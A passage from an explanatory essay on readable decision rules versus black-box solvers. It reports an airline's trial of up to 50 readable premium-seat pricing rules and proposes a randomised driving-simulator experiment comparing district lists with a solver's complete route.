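Unlike adherence, correction may require a readable rule only temporarily. Once the programmer has added the bridge's weight limit, the solver can use it too. An organisation could therefore build a readable rule to find mistakes in its model, correct them and then go back to the solver. It would need to keep the readable rule only if new mistakes kept appearing or if staff would not follow the solver.

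### Readable prices at an airline

Some organisations cannot use an unreadable rule. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large airline set prices for premium seats. Airlines publish the logic behind such prices through an industry system that accepts only explicit rules about a limited set of facts, such as the route, the departure time and how early the customer books. They cannot use a black box that needs other data, however good its prices are, so its adherence, in terms of the factory example, is zero.

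The researchers used boosted trees, trained on about 43 million transactions, to estimate how likely customers were to buy an upgrade at different prices. An optimiser then chose up to 50 pricing rules for each market. The airline set that limit as a compromise between revenue and complexity, so it evidently expected the limit to reduce revenue. Analysts could inspect and adjust the rules, although the demand estimates behind them came from a black-box model.

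The airline tried the rules in 12 markets in 2023 and updated them every week. It could not randomly offer different prices to otherwise identical customers, so the researchers compared these markets with a weighted mix of 30 others, chosen to match their revenue in the nine weeks before the trial. Over 17 weeks, upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9 per cent higher than in the comparison markets. Repeating the analysis on markets without the new prices suggested that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap (p = 0.032).

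The gain was 0.5 per cent in the first six weeks and 8.9 per cent in the remaining eleven. Drissi and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from how customers responded to the new prices. The two figures average 5.9 per cent over the whole period, a point less than the reported total but well above the airline's target of 2 to 3 per cent. The airline extended the trial from 12 to 17 weeks because it was going well, which may slightly inflate the result.

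The trial shows that data-driven pricing rules can beat the airline's old prices, which were flat and set by hand. It had no black-box arm, so it cannot show what the limit of 50 rules cost. The researchers believe analysts and managers trusted the rules because they could read them, and the airline has kept the system. They do not report how often analysts changed a rule or how much revenue their corrections added.

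### A test of district lists with real drivers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people do better with prescribed features than with a solver's plan. A driving simulator with recorded city traffic would be a practical place to start, since a computer can work out how long any route would have taken. Each driver would make many trips, and the experimenters would assign each trip at random to one of four kinds of advice:

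- the solver's complete route, as the control
- a list of districts from a small tree that the driver has learned
- a list of districts taken from the solver's route, without any rule behind it
- no advice.

With either list, the driver would have 60 seconds to choose the streets. The solver and the driver should see the same traffic information. The main measure would be the average travel time over all trips, including trips where the driver ignored the advice. If travel times for comparable trips have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, detecting a one-minute difference takes about 400 trips for each kind of advice, and more if some drivers are consistently faster than others.

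The computer could also find the fastest route that each list allows. The gap between that route and the driver's would show how much assuming a perfect user had inflated the earlier scores. Comparing the two kinds of list, after adjusting for each list's quality, would show whether drivers benefit from knowing the rule or only from being free to choose the streets. The trips without advice would measure the fallback, which was assumed to be 70 in the factory example.

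Before some trips, the experimenters could ask drivers which districts the tree will prescribe, to check that they understand the tree. On other trips, they could close a street or add a bridge that the van is too heavy to cross, and record who notices. They should recruit experienced couriers and newcomers to the city, to test Goerigk and colleagues' advice on which users should get features and which should get complete solutions. If that advice is right, the couriers should do better with the tree's districts and the newcomers with the solver's route.
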